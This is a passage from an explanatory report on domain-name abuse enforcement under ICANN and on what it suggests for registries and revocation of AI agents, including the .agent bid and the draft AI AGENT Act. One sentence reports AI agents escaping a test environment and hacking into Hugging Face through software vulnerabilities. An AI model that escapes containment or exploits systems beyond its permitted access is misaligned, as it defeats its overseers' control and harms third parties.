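# Domain-name abuse enforcement and what it offers for policing the operators of AI agents

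## Who issues domain names and who answers to whom

A domain name is the written address, such as example.com, that people use to reach a website or send email. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates each name into the numeric address of a computer on the internet. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the system and accredits the companies that sell names under endings such as .com and .org. Some of these companies' customers are criminals, and ICANN's contracts define "DNS abuse" as malware, botnets (networks of infected computers under remote control), phishing (tricking people into handing over information such as passwords), pharming (diverting people to fake sites), and spam when it delivers any of these. ICANN neither sells names nor owns the companies that do, so for more than two decades it has fought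 abuse indirectly, through contracts, complaints and the threat of withdrawing accreditation. Anyone who sets up a registry of AI agents, meaning software that acts with little supervision, will also have to police strangers indirectly and can learn from the long record of the DNS.

Fraudsters constantly imitate banks. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises the city's banks. Its *Scam alert related to banks* (2026) covers scams against at least five of them on a single July day, most involving a fake website and login screen. Five months earlier, HKMA (2026) warned the public about a copy of its own website, with a domain name that began with "hkma-gov" and ended in .org.

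For example, on 28 October 2025 somebody unconnected with Belfius, a bank owned by the Belgian state, registered pro-belfius.com. The bank later won the name through the UDRP, a private procedure for trademark complaints. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) decision, *Belfius Bank SA / Belfius Bank NV v. Name Redacted*, the name had led only to an inactive site, and the buyer had apparently used another person's name and contact details. If the site had instead gone live with a copy of the bank's login page, and customers had been receiving emails with links to it, who could have stopped it?

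### From the buyer up to ICANN

The buyer of a domain name is called the registrant. The registrant of pro-belfius.com was a customer, directly or through a middleman, of Hosting Concepts B.V., which trades as Registrar.eu. Hosting Concepts is one of the more than two thousand registrars that ICANN had accredited when it published *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023). Every registrant must supply a name, postal address, email address and phone number, and accept the registrar's terms. That agreement is the only contract the registrant signs, and the yearly price of the name is usually all the registrant pays for it.

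Some registrants buy their domain names through a reseller, often a web-design or hosting firm that sells a registrar's names alongside its own services. A reseller has a contract with the registrar but not with ICANN, which does not accredit resellers. ICANN holds the registrar responsible for the registrar services the reseller provides, so a registrant who bought through a reseller may never have heard of the company accountable to ICANN for the name.

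The registrar in turn has contracts with two organizations above it. One is ICANN, through the Registrar Accreditation Agreement. The other is the registry, the company that keeps the master list of names under one ending, such as Verisign for .com. The registrar pays the registry a wholesale price for every name. According to a blog post by the hosting company ICDSoft, most of what a customer pays goes to the registry, but this is weak evidence, and the share varies by ending and by registrar.

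The Registry Agreement is the contract between the registry and ICANN. A chart from ICANN (2013) shows a separate agreement at each link in the chain. The registry normally has no contract with the registrant and deals with them through the registrar. Both the registry and the registrar pay ICANN fees that depend partly on how many names they handle, so ICANN earns a little when a phisher buys a name.

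ICANN has contracts with the registry and the registrar, but not with the reseller, the registrant or the hosting company, which rents out the server for the fake login page. The hosting company is outside the chain of contracts unless it is also the registrar or reseller, which is common because many registrars sell hosting. Belfius, the bank, can write to these companies, complain to ICANN about them or go to court, but it has no contract with anyone involved in the fraud.

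### What suspension does and what it leaves running

When a customer clicks the link in the fraudulent email, their phone or laptop sends the domain name to a recursive resolver, a server that looks up names for other machines. Most devices use one run by their internet provider, according to the Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025). Unless the resolver has a recent copy of the answer, it queries one of the root servers, which hold the list of all endings, for the location of the .com registry's servers. Those servers publish the zone file, the registry's list of working names. The entry for pro-belfius.com lists the servers that the registrant has chosen to hold the name's details, and the resolver gets the numeric address, known as the IP address, from them. The browser then connects to the machine at that address. The DNS plays no further part, and the fake page never passes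 through the registrar, the registry or ICANN.

A registry suspends a name by giving it a status called serverHold, which removes it from the zone file. A registrar can do the same with its own status, clientHold. Once stored copies of the old answer expire, the lookup fails at the .com step for every resolver in the world. An internet provider that blocks a name on its own resolver achieves much less, because customers can switch resolvers or use a virtual private network. *DNS Blocking Revisited* describes these and other ways around a block.

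Suspending a domain name takes every page under it offline, including those at subdomains such as login.pro-belfius.com, and stops its email. The gTLD Registries Stakeholder Group, the registries' association within ICANN, notes in *Combatting DNS Abuse* (2021) that a registry cannot suspend one subdomain and leave the rest working. This hardly matters for a site that exists only to steal passwords, but it matters a great deal for anyone else. ARTICLE 19 (2026), which campaigns for freedom of expression, describes three Indian youth groups whose websites and email stopped working without notice in July 2020, during a campaign against a proposed environmental rule. It took them some time to discover that the registry for India's national domain ending had disabled their names.

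The server, meanwhile, keeps running with the fake login page on it, and anyone who knows its IP address may still be able to open the page. Rowena Schoo of the NetBeacon Institute, which builds free tools for reporting abuse, told Catania (2026) in *Tackling DNS Abuse*: "Suspension is disruption, not content deletion." The same content can also come back under another name. When the file-sharing search site torrentz.eu lost its name in 2014, its operators immediately registered five new ones under other endings, according to the Icelandic registry ISNIC (2014), and the site carried on.

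A phishing site recovers from suspension less easily than a file-sharing site, whose regular visitors will look for its new address. A bank's customers don't look for the fake site. They reach it through links in messages already sent, and suspending the domain name breaks all of those links at once. The fraudster then needs a new name and a new mailing. A raw IP address is a poor substitute for a domain name because it doesn't resemble the bank's address.

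The companies around the site can each reach a different part of it:

| Who | What they can switch off | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant | The pages, the server account and the name | Nothing, if the registrant wants the site gone |
| Hosting company | The server or the files on it | The name, which the registrant can point at another host |
| Registrar | Any name it has registered, for web and email alike | The server, its IP address and the content |
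| Registry | Any name under its ending, whichever registrar sold it | The server, its IP address and the content |
| ICANN | No individual name | Everything |

Besides suspending a name, a registry can lock it, so that nobody can transfer, delete or edit it during an investigation. It can also redirect the name to a different server, which is how police put up a seizure notice and how security researchers count the victims of a piece of malware. Registries usually transfer a name to someone else only on a court's order. Deletion is among the least useful remedies, because the name goes back on sale and the same fraudster can buy it again.

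The *CPH Guide to Abuse Reporting* (2021) comes from the Contracted Parties House, which represents registries and registrars within ICANN. It recommends sending complaints about content first to the hosting company, the registrant or the email provider, and complaints about DNS abuse first to the registrar and then to the registry. A fake login page is both a content problem and DNS abuse, so Belfius would do well to write to the host and the registrar on the same day.

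The right choice also depends on who owns the name. Sometimes an attacker breaks into an honest owner's website and hides the fake login page there, which the industry calls a compromised domain. Suspending the name then punishes the owner, while the host or the owner can remove the page with far less damage. In NetBeacon's figures for September 2025, which Schoo gave to Catania, 16% of phishing domains were compromised and 84% were malicious registrations, meaning names bought to do harm. Pro-belfius.com, with its borrowed identity, looks like a malicious registration.

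### Where ICANN's authority stops

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) allow it to negotiate and enforce agreements, but state that it holds no regulatory authority from any government. Outside its narrow technical mission, ICANN may not impose rules on services that use domain names or on the content they carry. Governments advise it through a Governmental Advisory Committee.

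The agreements have force because ICANN coordinates which endings appear in the root. ICANN At-Large's *Contracted Party Agreements Background* explains that a company must sign the Registry Agreement to run a generic ending, and must obtain accreditation to sell names with direct access to the registries. Both kinds of company also commit to policies that ICANN's members work out later, so ICANN can add some rules without renegotiating each contract. Since April 2024, the contracts have included a duty to act against DNS abuse. ARTICLE 19 interprets the short list of abuses as a deliberate choice to keep registrars and registries from judging what people may publish.

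ICANN says on its complaints page that it can enforce only these agreements and policies, and that it has neither the contractual authority nor the technical ability to return a lost domain name to its owner. If Belfius had written to ICANN about a live phishing site, ICANN could have asked whether the registrar was meeting its obligations, but it could not have taken the site down.

All this applies to generic top-level domains (gTLDs), such as .com, .org and .top. Country-code top-level domains (ccTLDs), such as .uk, .de and .cn, work differently, because an independent manager runs each one, generally under local law, according to CENTR, the association of European national registries. ICANN does not accredit registrars for ccTLDs, set policy for them or, in most cases, have any contractual power to discipline their managers. It does have agreements with some managers, including those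 of .au, .jp and .ke. Bruce Tonkin put the number of ccTLD managers with contracts at about five in a post to an ICANN mailing list. Even with these exceptions, many domain names remain outside ICANN's contracts. ccTLDs account for nearly 40% of the world's registrations, according to *Introduction to the ccNSO* by Biyi Oladipo, vice-chair of the council that represents ccTLD managers within ICANN, and five of the ten largest top-level domains are ccTLDs.

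Country endings can have their own rules even though ICANN has little oversight of them. The Channel Islands registry's *Takedown Requests (Guidance)* dates the suspension clauses in its customer agreements to the mid-1990s, before ICANN existed. But these rules are made and enforced locally. In March 2025 the Nicaraguan government ordered the national engineering university, which runs .ni, to shut off the names of four independent news outlets, and the university did so. ARTICLE 19 notes that the matter lay beyond ICANN's reach. A fraudster who chooses a country ending over .com also faces a different rule-maker, which may be stricter than ICANN or may barely exist.

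### AI agents and the shared problem

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as browsing, buying or writing code, with limited step-by-step supervision. The developer makes the model or the agent software. The operator, whom some laws and papers call the deployer, runs an agent and sets its task. If a travel firm rents a language model from an AI company and uses it to run an agent that books hotels, the travel firm is the operator and the AI company is the developer. One company can be both. An agent registry would list each agent's identifier with its operator and other data, and the operator's role would be roughly that of the registrant in the DNS. The comparison is limited because an agent can do harm that its operator never asked for, while a domain name does nothing by itself.

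In both settings, a rule-maker has to reach a wrongdoer through companies that earn money from that wrongdoer. ICANN cannot act directly against the person who registered pro-belfius.com, but it can press the registrar, which has that person as a paying customer, and the registry, which takes a share of the payment. Christian Dawson, who heads the i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure firms, argued in *The Question Isn't Whether the Harm Is Real* (July 2026) that the scale of online harm does not settle who has to act on it. His logic is correct, but it also suits companies that would prefer someone else to act. ARTICLE 19 interviewed people from 11 registries and 4 registrars and found each side trying to pass responsibility for suspension decisions to the other. It also concluded that profit largely guides how gTLD registries respond to abuse. The evidence on registrars'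 motives is thin because the sample included only four of them.

Registrars have mixed financial incentives to police abuse. Schoo points out that malicious customers do not renew their names and that registrars have to pay staff to investigate them, so a registrar that does the work properly may lose money on every phisher. A registrar that does no work avoids the cost of investigating. The consequences of mistakes are also uneven. A registrar that wrongly takes a real bank offline will hear about it within minutes, while the losses from a fake bank left online fall on people who have never heard of the registrar.

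For AI agents, the companies in the middle would be the developers that sell access to their models, the cloud firms that host the agents, and perhaps the agent registries, if they charge for a listing. An operator that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines may have no such supplier to pressure. Where a supplier exists, it will often have more at stake than a registrar does, because a large operator could be one of a developer's best accounts, while a phisher pays a registrar only for a few names.

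## Registries of AI agents and what removal from one does

A domain name stops working when its registry removes it, but an AI agent runs whether or not a registry lists it. Several groups have still designed agent registries, often modeled on the DNS, so that a website or another agent (the relying party) can find out who is behind the agent it is dealing with. Revocation, which cancels an agent's listing or the digital credential that proves it, stops the agent only where a relying party checks and turns the agent away.

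In late 2026 most of these registries were still drafts, prototypes or applications, and no operator had to join any of them. A bill in the US Senate would require registration for agents that act for consumers on the largest online platforms.

### Registries that build on domain names

The Agent Name Service (ANS) follows the existing DNS most closely. Ken Huang, Vineeth Sai Narajala and colleagues proposed it in May 2025, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software, took it up. GoDaddy, the largest domain registrar, opened a working version to developers that November. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, is also involved.

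In GoDaddy's version, an operator who wants to list an agent first proves control of a domain name. GoDaddy, acting as the registration authority, then issues a certificate that ties a specific version of the agent to that name, and records the event in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The check establishes that the operator controls the name, but not who the operator is. The buyer of pro-belfius.com, who had apparently used someone else's contact details, could have passed it. Because each listing depends on a domain name, the DNS's existing means of enforcement also apply to agents in ANS. If a registrar suspends the name, other agents can no longer find the agent at its listed address.

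The Agent Community, a group with nearly 30,000 members, applied to ICANN on 12 August 2026 for .agent, a top-level domain for AI agents, in the first application round for new top-level domains since 2012. A .agent name is meant to show that an identifiable person or organisation has accepted responsibility for the agents using it, according to *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026). Anyone dealing with such an agent could verify this, but the operator's identity could stay private until somebody had good reason to ask for it.

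Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, supports the bid and discloses that she advises it. She argues that because an AI does not fear prison and anyone can copy it, each agent should be tied to people who can suffer consequences. She thinks ICANN itself regulates very little, but that its system is useful to build on because a registry can set its own conditions, as the registries for .edu and .gov do. She would also make operators buy liability insurance, because she believes an insurer with money at risk judges better than a marketing firm.

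Her argument is convincing about who gets a name but less convincing about what happens afterwards. A community applicant's rules on who may register go into its contract with ICANN, but ICANN's *What criteria are used to evaluate Registry Voluntary Commitments* requires such rules to be objective and measurable, and excludes any restriction based on content. An insurance requirement would probably qualify, but a rule that agents must not mislead customers might not, because much of what an agent does consists of words and the rule could count as a restriction on content.

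Under its *agent DNS Abuse Policy* (2026), the Open Agent Registry, which is bidding to run .agent, would act on the same five kinds of abuse that ICANN's contracts already cover, and could suspend a name. It would not judge the content of registrants' services. If a travel firm used a .agent name for an agent that overcharged its customers, a relying party might easily find out who was responsible, but the registry would have no reason to act under its abuse policy.

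The Agent Community may not get the .agent ending. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* counts 13 applicants for it on the list ICANN published in October 2026, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's Charleston Road Registry. Under ICANN's rules, a community can take priority over rival applicants if an independent panel gives it at least 12 out of 16 points. According to the Agent Community, up to six points depend on whether the community is real and established, four on its link to the name, four on its endorsements, and only two on its registration policies, which would hold operators to account.

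If the bid falls short, the contest goes to an auction, which Dyson expects the community to lose because it lacks the money. The winner could then set its own rules on who gets a name, who loses one and what names cost. Open Agent Registry is also a company, and the Agent Community concedes that the same objection applies to it.

Some of the 13 may have dropped out since then. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* (2026) reported in November that 152 applications across the round had switched to a different ending and nine applicants had withdrawn. The evaluators will consider public comments sent before 16 March 2027. The community itself says that even the best outcome is years away.

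### Registries with governance of their own

Other designers have copied the structure of the DNS without using its names. The closest copy is *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an Internet-Draft. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, but a draft has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it. Drake proposes a governance authority that accredits registries and registrars. The registries would keep the master records, and competing registrars would enrol agents and sell them readable names.

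Drake's main addition is to have a registrar tie each identity to a security chip holding a secret key that nobody can copy out. Many computers and some USB security keys contain such a chip. An operator who wanted a thousand identities would therefore need a thousand devices. Drake argues that this makes large-scale identity fraud uneconomic, which is plausible for a spammer who needs thousands of identities, but a fraudster who needs only one could buy a USB key for a few tens of dollars. Agents without such hardware may also enrol, at the lowest of five trust levels, and relying parties can treat them with more suspicion.

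An identity in this system is permanent. Drake compares the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department". A registrar can cancel the link to a lost or stolen device, and a readable name can lapse, but the identity and its history stay on record. Relying parties decide which agents to refuse, with help from separate services that score agents' reputations. Permanence prevents anyone from taking over a discredited identity, whereas a deleted domain name goes back on sale. But the draft makes human operators optional. An agent with a permanent bad reputation and no operator is the case that worries Dyson, because there is nobody to punish.

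Drake's proposal had made little progress. Drake intended the April 2026 version to become a standard, but the May version had only experimental status and was due to expire on 24 November unless Drake renewed it. It lists implementations by Drake's company, 1id.com, which issues the identities, and by two relying parties.

OpenAgenet comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes a central "root platform" with registrar nodes around it. An agent's controller signs a description of the agent and submits it to a registrar node, which checks it and passes it to the root platform. The root platform verifies the submission and publishes a signed proof, and discovery nodes copy the result so that others can search for the agent.

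The root platform also issues the credentials that registrar nodes need to take part, and it can suspend a node. It therefore combines ICANN's power over registrars with a registry's control of the master list, so its operator could keep both agents and registrars out of the published list. That would make enforcement quick, but it would also make mistakes and political pressure more dangerous. Xu calls the system an evolving reference architecture and lists cooperation between several root platforms among the work still to do.

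The NANDA index, from a project that began at the MIT Media Lab, is the loosest of the designs. In *Beyond DNS* (2025), Ramesh Raskar and colleagues propose a small central index in which each entry points to a longer signed document about the agent. Companies and governments could run their own registries and connect them to the index. No equivalent of ICANN would accredit these registries or hold them to account for listing fraudulent agents. NANDA was a research project with prototype software.

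### The registry in the AI AGENT Act

U.S. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The bill was pending in the Senate's commerce committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. The provisions and figures below come from a discussion draft that Warner released three weeks before introducing the bill, and the introduced version may differ on some of them.

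The bill is mainly about competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to let people have an agent act for them. The agent could shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as its user. In exchange, the agent's provider would have to register.

The U.S. Senate draft requires providers, which can be companies offering agents to the public or people running one for their own use, to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before their agents use the access route a platform maintains for them. The FTC may allow providers to register by vouching for themselves. Either the FTC or a certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. Because access depends on registering, not on passing the evaluation, a dishonest provider might have access for almost six months before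 anyone looked closely at it.

Under the draft, the FTC could recognise independent certification bodies, which would publish standards and periodically assess agents against them. A certificate would create a presumption that the provider complies, which evidence could overturn. The FTC could not recognise a body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. But a certifier could still earn all its revenue from the providers it assesses, and it could lose customers if it failed too many of them. Registrars have a similar incentive to be lenient when they decide whether to suspend a paying customer's domain name.

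Only the FTC can deregister a provider, and it may do so when the provider or one of its agents violates the bill's duties, which include protecting users' data, avoiding foreseeable harm to users and keeping real-time records of what the agent does. Deregistration applies to the provider and so to every agent it offers, which makes it more like withdrawing a registrar's accreditation than suspending one domain name.

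A platform may refuse a single agent if its provider has failed to register, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity, or if its user has withdrawn consent. It may also refuse an agent that fails the platform's published privacy and security standards, but it must then report the refusal to the FTC, tell the provider why and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. It can keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider may appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported.

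The effect of deregistration on an agent's access is less clear. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a system in which only registered agents can reach large platforms. But CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the FTC could remove a provider from its list and still be unable to bar platforms from dealing with it. The draft supports that reading, because it states that a platform "may" refuse an unregistered provider's agent and never requires it to. The legal risk falls on the provider, which could face fines that count each affected user as a separate violation if it kept using the access route after removal.

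### Who would fill each role

The table matches each design to the companies and bodies that run the DNS.

| Design | ICANN's role | Registry | Registrar | Registrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | ICANN, but only for the underlying domain name | The public log of listed agents | A registration authority, such as GoDaddy | Whoever controls the domain name |
| Community bid for .agent | ICANN | Open Agent Registry, Inc. | ICANN-accredited registrars | An operator that accepts responsibility for its agents |
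| Drake's draft | A governance authority | Accredited registries | Accredited registrars | The agent, with or without an operator |
| OpenAgenet | The root platform | The root platform | Registrar nodes | Whoever controls the agent |
| NANDA index | Nobody | A shared index linked to many registries | Whichever registry enrols the agent | The agent's developer or operator |
| S. 5051 | The FTC | The FTC | Nobody, though certification bodies do some of the checking | The agent's provider |

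The FTC would be the only rule-maker in the table with statutory powers. ICANN and the proposed authorities in the other designs depend on agreements or on others' willingness to use their lists.

### How a revocation takes effect

Suppose a travel firm's agent has been taking bookings for hotel rooms that do not exist. It also does real business with hotel websites, where it presents a credential from an agent registry. Somebody reports the fraud.

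First, the issuer of the credential has to decide to cancel it. This step is likely to take the longest because somebody has to investigate. Industry rules give the companies that issue certificates for secure websites 24 hours to cancel a certificate after learning that its key has been stolen, and up to five days in less urgent cases. The draft AI AGENT Act sets no deadline for deregistering a provider.

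Next, the issuer publishes the change. In 2025, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, finished a shared format for this, the Bitstring Status List. The issuer puts a row of at least 131,072 ones and zeros online and gives each credential a fixed place in it. To cancel a credential, the issuer changes its 0 to a 1. Because one file covers so many credentials, a hotel can download it without revealing which agent it is checking.

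When the agent asks for a room, the hotel's software, as the relying party, verifies the issuer's signature on the credential and looks up the credential's entry in the issuer's status list. The software normally keeps a copy of the list to save time, and the W3C's default is to fetch a new one after five minutes. So an agent could go on booking for about five minutes after the issuer published a change to the credential's status.

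Finally, the hotel's software refuses the request. The agent is still running, and it can try the next hotel.

Other systems are slower. Drake's registrars would issue login tokens, which a service can verify by their signature alone. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a stolen or cancelled token until it expires. Tokens of this kind from Microsoft's cloud login service last 60 to 90 minutes by default. Microsoft also offers a faster system that notifies participating services when an account loses access, but warns that the notice can still take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Raskar and colleagues promise revocation in under a second for the NANDA index, but that is a design goal and gives little indication of how long a busy hotel website would take to act on a revocation.

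A suspended .com name can keep working for some people for up to 48 hours, because the registry allows resolvers to store the name's entry for two days. Removal from a well-built agent registry could take effect sooner.

### Why a delisted agent keeps running

To open pro-belfius.com by name, a browser has to look up its address, which comes from the .com registry either directly or through a stored copy. This lookup is part of making the connection, so nobody has to remember to do it. A hotel's website, by contrast, can take a booking from an AI agent without checking any agent registry. The check is an extra step that brings the hotel no bookings, and skipping it usually does no visible harm.

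An agent can also contact its victims directly, while a phishing site has to wait for them to arrive. Dyson similarly contrasts websites, which are portals, with agents that start actions and negotiate. Taking away an agent's name or listing makes it harder to find, which would badly hurt an agent that sells its services to other agents but hardly affect one that mainly sends messages and places orders. Stopping the program itself requires cutting off the computer or the model it runs on, and that power belongs to a cloud host or a developer.

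The history of website certificates suggests that parties relying on an agent registry will often not check whether an agent has been removed. Browsers are supposed to reject a certificate that its issuer has cancelled. In 2015 Yabing Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system, and found that browsers often did not check for cancellation and that mobile browsers never did. Checking took time and bandwidth, and users notice a slow page more readily than a missing check. Browser makers have improved since then, and in 2025 Mozilla built compressed lists of cancelled certificates into Firefox so that it could check them without slowing the page. But that came long after certificates and cancellation lists had become routine, and agent registries are only starting.

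Credential checks also do not stop an agent that breaks in by exploiting a vulnerability, because it does not need a valid credential. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face by exploiting vulnerabilities in its systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

### Whether platforms could close the gap

Revocation can matter even if only some websites check for it. An agent that shops, posts and manages accounts for consumers is of little use if the largest marketplaces, social networks and payment services refuse it. If those companies all checked the same registry, removal from it could affect a consumer agent roughly as domain suspension affects a website. Drake likewise measures the value of an identity system by how many services rely on it and how heavily.

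S. 5051 would push in this direction. Its threshold of 50 million customers covers the platforms that consumer agents most need, and the bill directs the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop ways of checking an agent's registration and passing on revocations in real time. Platforms also have their own reasons to check, because they lose money and customers to fraudulent agents. I see no good reason to think the gap would stay wide for agents that use the official access route.

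Many agents will not use that route. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls its user's browser and deals with the platform as though it were the user. Such an agent presents no credential, so there is nothing to revoke. The platform would have to recognise it as an agent from its behaviour, and Nemethi notes that an agent imitating a person can look identical from outside to one with an accountable operator.

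Platforms' motives are mixed as well. The draft permits them to refuse unregistered agents but doesn't require it, so a platform could keep admitting a deregistered agent that brought in a lot of business. A platform might also welcome an excuse to refuse a rival's agent while favouring its own, which is why the draft provides for reports, reasons and appeals when an agent is refused on security grounds. These safeguards protect honest providers, but they also make each refusal more work for the platform.

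Outside the large platforms there may be no relying party, because the people an agent emails or telephones directly have no software to check a registry. The .agent bid has an advantage over the other designs here, since a person can see the ending of a name without special tools. But honest operators would keep using .com and other endings, so the absence of .agent would not warn anyone.

A registry can therefore shut out an agent that identifies itself, but only from platforms that check credentials. For revocation to affect other agents, platforms would have to turn away all visitors without credentials, most of whom are people. A website that admits people anonymously will also admit any agent that can pass for a person.

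## Accreditation as a condition of selling names

ICANN has ordinarily required gTLD registries, such as the company that runs .com, to use accredited registrars, according to its *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, the standard contract that every registrar signs. A firm without accreditation can sell .com names only as a reseller, on terms that a registrar sets. Much of ICANN's power over registrars comes from its ability to cut off their direct access to the registries. A hotel, by contrast, can take a booking from an AI agent without checking any agent registry.

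### What an applicant must show, sign and pay

An applicant pays ICANN $3,500, which ICANN keeps even if it rejects the application. The applicant must also show that it has the money to run the business. According to ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation* page, $70,000 in cash or guaranteed credit is enough, and ICANN accepts less from a company that expects few sales, has unusually low costs or belongs to the same group as a well-funded registrar.

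Under ICANN's *Instructions for Completing the Registrar Accreditation Application*, an applicant must also check its officers, directors, managers and anyone who owns 5% or more against a list on the form. The list includes felony convictions for financial crimes, and the applicant must give details of any match. It must also say whether any of these people controls, or used to control, another registrar or a registry.

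Most of the remaining questions concern the applicant's competence in areas such as security, backups and staffing, and what would happen to customers if the business failed. On abuse, the applicant only has to show where its website explains how complaints are handled and confirm that it understands the contract. ICANN says its guidelines "do not set high threshold requirements", and that it wants to accredit every company able to do the job. This suits a system built partly to create competition among sellers, but it means the entry checks reveal little about how willing an applicant will be to act against its own customers.

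The agreement still contains a clause requiring registrars to carry $500,000 of commercial general liability insurance, but ICANN's board waived it in September 2015, after sixteen years. ICANN (2015) explained that such policies generally cover accidents on a company's premises and would not pay out if a registrar failed to renew a customer's name. The insurance therefore did little for registrants, and the requirement kept some companies out because policies were expensive or hard to find in parts of Africa and South America. The required cover was about 157 times GDP per person in Nigeria, compared with nine times in the United States.

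A successful applicant signs the accreditation agreement for five years. ICANN's *How to Become a Registrar* also requires a data escrow contract, under which the registrar deposits copies of its customers' registration details with an independent agent. If the accreditation ends, the agent releases the data to ICANN so that another registrar can take over the names. Without escrow, withdrawing accreditation would harm honest registrants, and ICANN would have good reason to avoid it. Murphy (2026), who covers the industry on the news site Domain Incite, reports that when ICANN terminated the accreditation of 0101 Internet, a Hong Kong registrar, in January 2026, it had about 1,200 names to move and alleged that the company had not been depositing its data.

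Each registrar pays ICANN $4,000 a year, plus variable fees. In a letter to registrars, Fessenden (2026), an ICANN vice president, put the transaction fee at 20 cents per year of registration. ICANN also divides $3.8 million a year among all registrars, with relief for some. In the year to June 2023, registrars paid $53.7 million of ICANN's $150 million in funding, according to ICANN (2023), so more than a third of its money came from companies it has to discipline. ICANN also needs their consent to part of this money, because registrars that together pay two-thirds of all registrar fees must approve the variable fees.

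Accreditation renews after five years unless the registrar is in breach, no longer meets the criteria, or has received three or more notices of material breach in the previous two years. ICANN does not always apply these conditions. Domain Incite's *"Bulletproof" registrar gets an ICANN bollocking* and the posts below it report that in June 2025 ICANN renewed the accreditation of Wanyuhulian Technology, a Chinese company that was at least nine months behind with its fees and had not sent in the form naming its officers and owners. ICANN terminated the agreement in May 2026.

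### One owner, hundreds of registrars

ICANN accredits companies, and one owner can set up many of them. In September 2026 the owner of DropCatch.com added 300 registrars, named DropCatch.com 1546 LLC through DropCatch.com 1845 LLC. This brought its total to more than 1,500 of the 3,323 accredited registrars, almost 47% (Murphy 2026, *DropCatch acquires 300 more registrars*). Newfold Digital, which owns the rival SnapNames, had over 500. Gname, a Singaporean company, also had over 500 in May 2025 (Murphy 2025, *Gname adds another 200 registrars*). If Gname has kept them, three owners hold about three-quarters of all accreditations.

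These companies are drop-catchers, which compete to register valuable names that their previous owners let expire. Registries limit how many connections each registrar can make, as Domain Incite's *Amazon planning new push into registrar market?* explains, so a company with more accreditations has more chances of getting a name. Gname's 200 extra registrars cost $700,000 in application fees and add $800,000 a year in flat fees. At the same rate, DropCatch's registrars cost it over $6 million a year.

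ICANN allows one owner to hold many accreditations, and it profits from this. In its budget for that fiscal year, it had predicted 40 new registrars in total, a fifth of the number Gname alone added in May. The spending is also good evidence that direct access to the registries is valuable, although drop-catchers value it for speed, and an ordinary registrar needs only one accreditation. Multiple accreditations make enforcement weaker, because an owner with hundreds loses little if ICANN terminates one.

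### Owners who lose an accreditation

The agreement has a narrow rule for groups of registrars under common control. It applies when ICANN terminates one registrar in a group for misconduct that materially harmed consumers or the public interest, and the registrar does not overturn the decision in arbitration. The other registrars keep their accreditations. One of them breaches its own contract only if the same misconduct continues in the group and that registrar does not correct the problem within 15 days of written notice from ICANN. The rule defines control broadly, including indirect control through shares, contracts or credit, but ICANN can apply the rule only if it knows who controls each company.

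ICANN could take years to find out who ran a registrar, as it did with Dynamic Dolphin, a Colorado company that spammers favoured. In 2008 the journalist Brian Krebs asked ICANN to investigate whether Scott Richter, a spammer who had pleaded guilty to grand larceny in 2003, ran it. ICANN replied that it was not clear whether Richter was an officer, according to Krebs on Security (2013). ICANN began asking the company for records in February 2013, and in October it issued a notice of breach because Richter was an officer and director with a felony conviction.

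Five days later the company removed Richter as an officer. ICANN then asked who held the voting shares. The company twice asked why it had to answer, then disclosed that Richter owned the whole company. ICANN terminated the agreement because the company had left this out of its application (ICANN, *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, 2013). This was almost five years after Krebs raised the matter. Krebs had also drawn attention to the head of the Estonian registrar EstDomains, whose convictions for card fraud, money laundering and forgery led ICANN to act against that company.

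Both cases are more than a decade old, and registrars now have to file a form naming their officers and owners. Wanyuhulian's renewal without that form suggests that ICANN has not always insisted on it.

Documented cases of a terminated owner returning under a new name are harder to find. The closest case involves two Chinese registrars, EJEE Group Beijing and VIP Internet Industry, which ICANN terminated in 2025 for unpaid fees. Murphy reports that they shared contact details and were apparently run by someone whose registrar ICANN had terminated in 2017. That person may have held all three accreditations at once, so the case is weak evidence of a return. But if Murphy is right, the 2017 termination did not put them out of the business.

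A barred owner might also buy a company that is already accredited. ICANN then requires proof of the purchase and a statement that the registrar still meets the criteria, due within seven days under the 2013 agreement. ICANN could act on a false statement, but only if someone discovered it.

Becoming a reseller is easier still, because it takes no accreditation. Registrars are responsible to ICANN for their resellers and must have written contracts with them. A reseller must not claim to be accredited, and must tell any customer who asks which registrar the name is registered through. Registrars copy such duties into their own terms, as Com Laude does in *ICANN obligations relating to the provision of registrar services by third parties*. If a reseller causes its registrar to breach its agreement with ICANN, the registrar must take reasonable steps to enforce its contract with the reseller.

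The reseller clause does not require a registrar to check who owns a reseller, and it does not stop a reseller dropped by one registrar from signing up with another. ICANN could pressure the registrar, but the registrar might earn a good deal from the reseller's customers. Richter could have lost Dynamic Dolphin and still sold names through another registrar's accreditation.

### What most terminations are for

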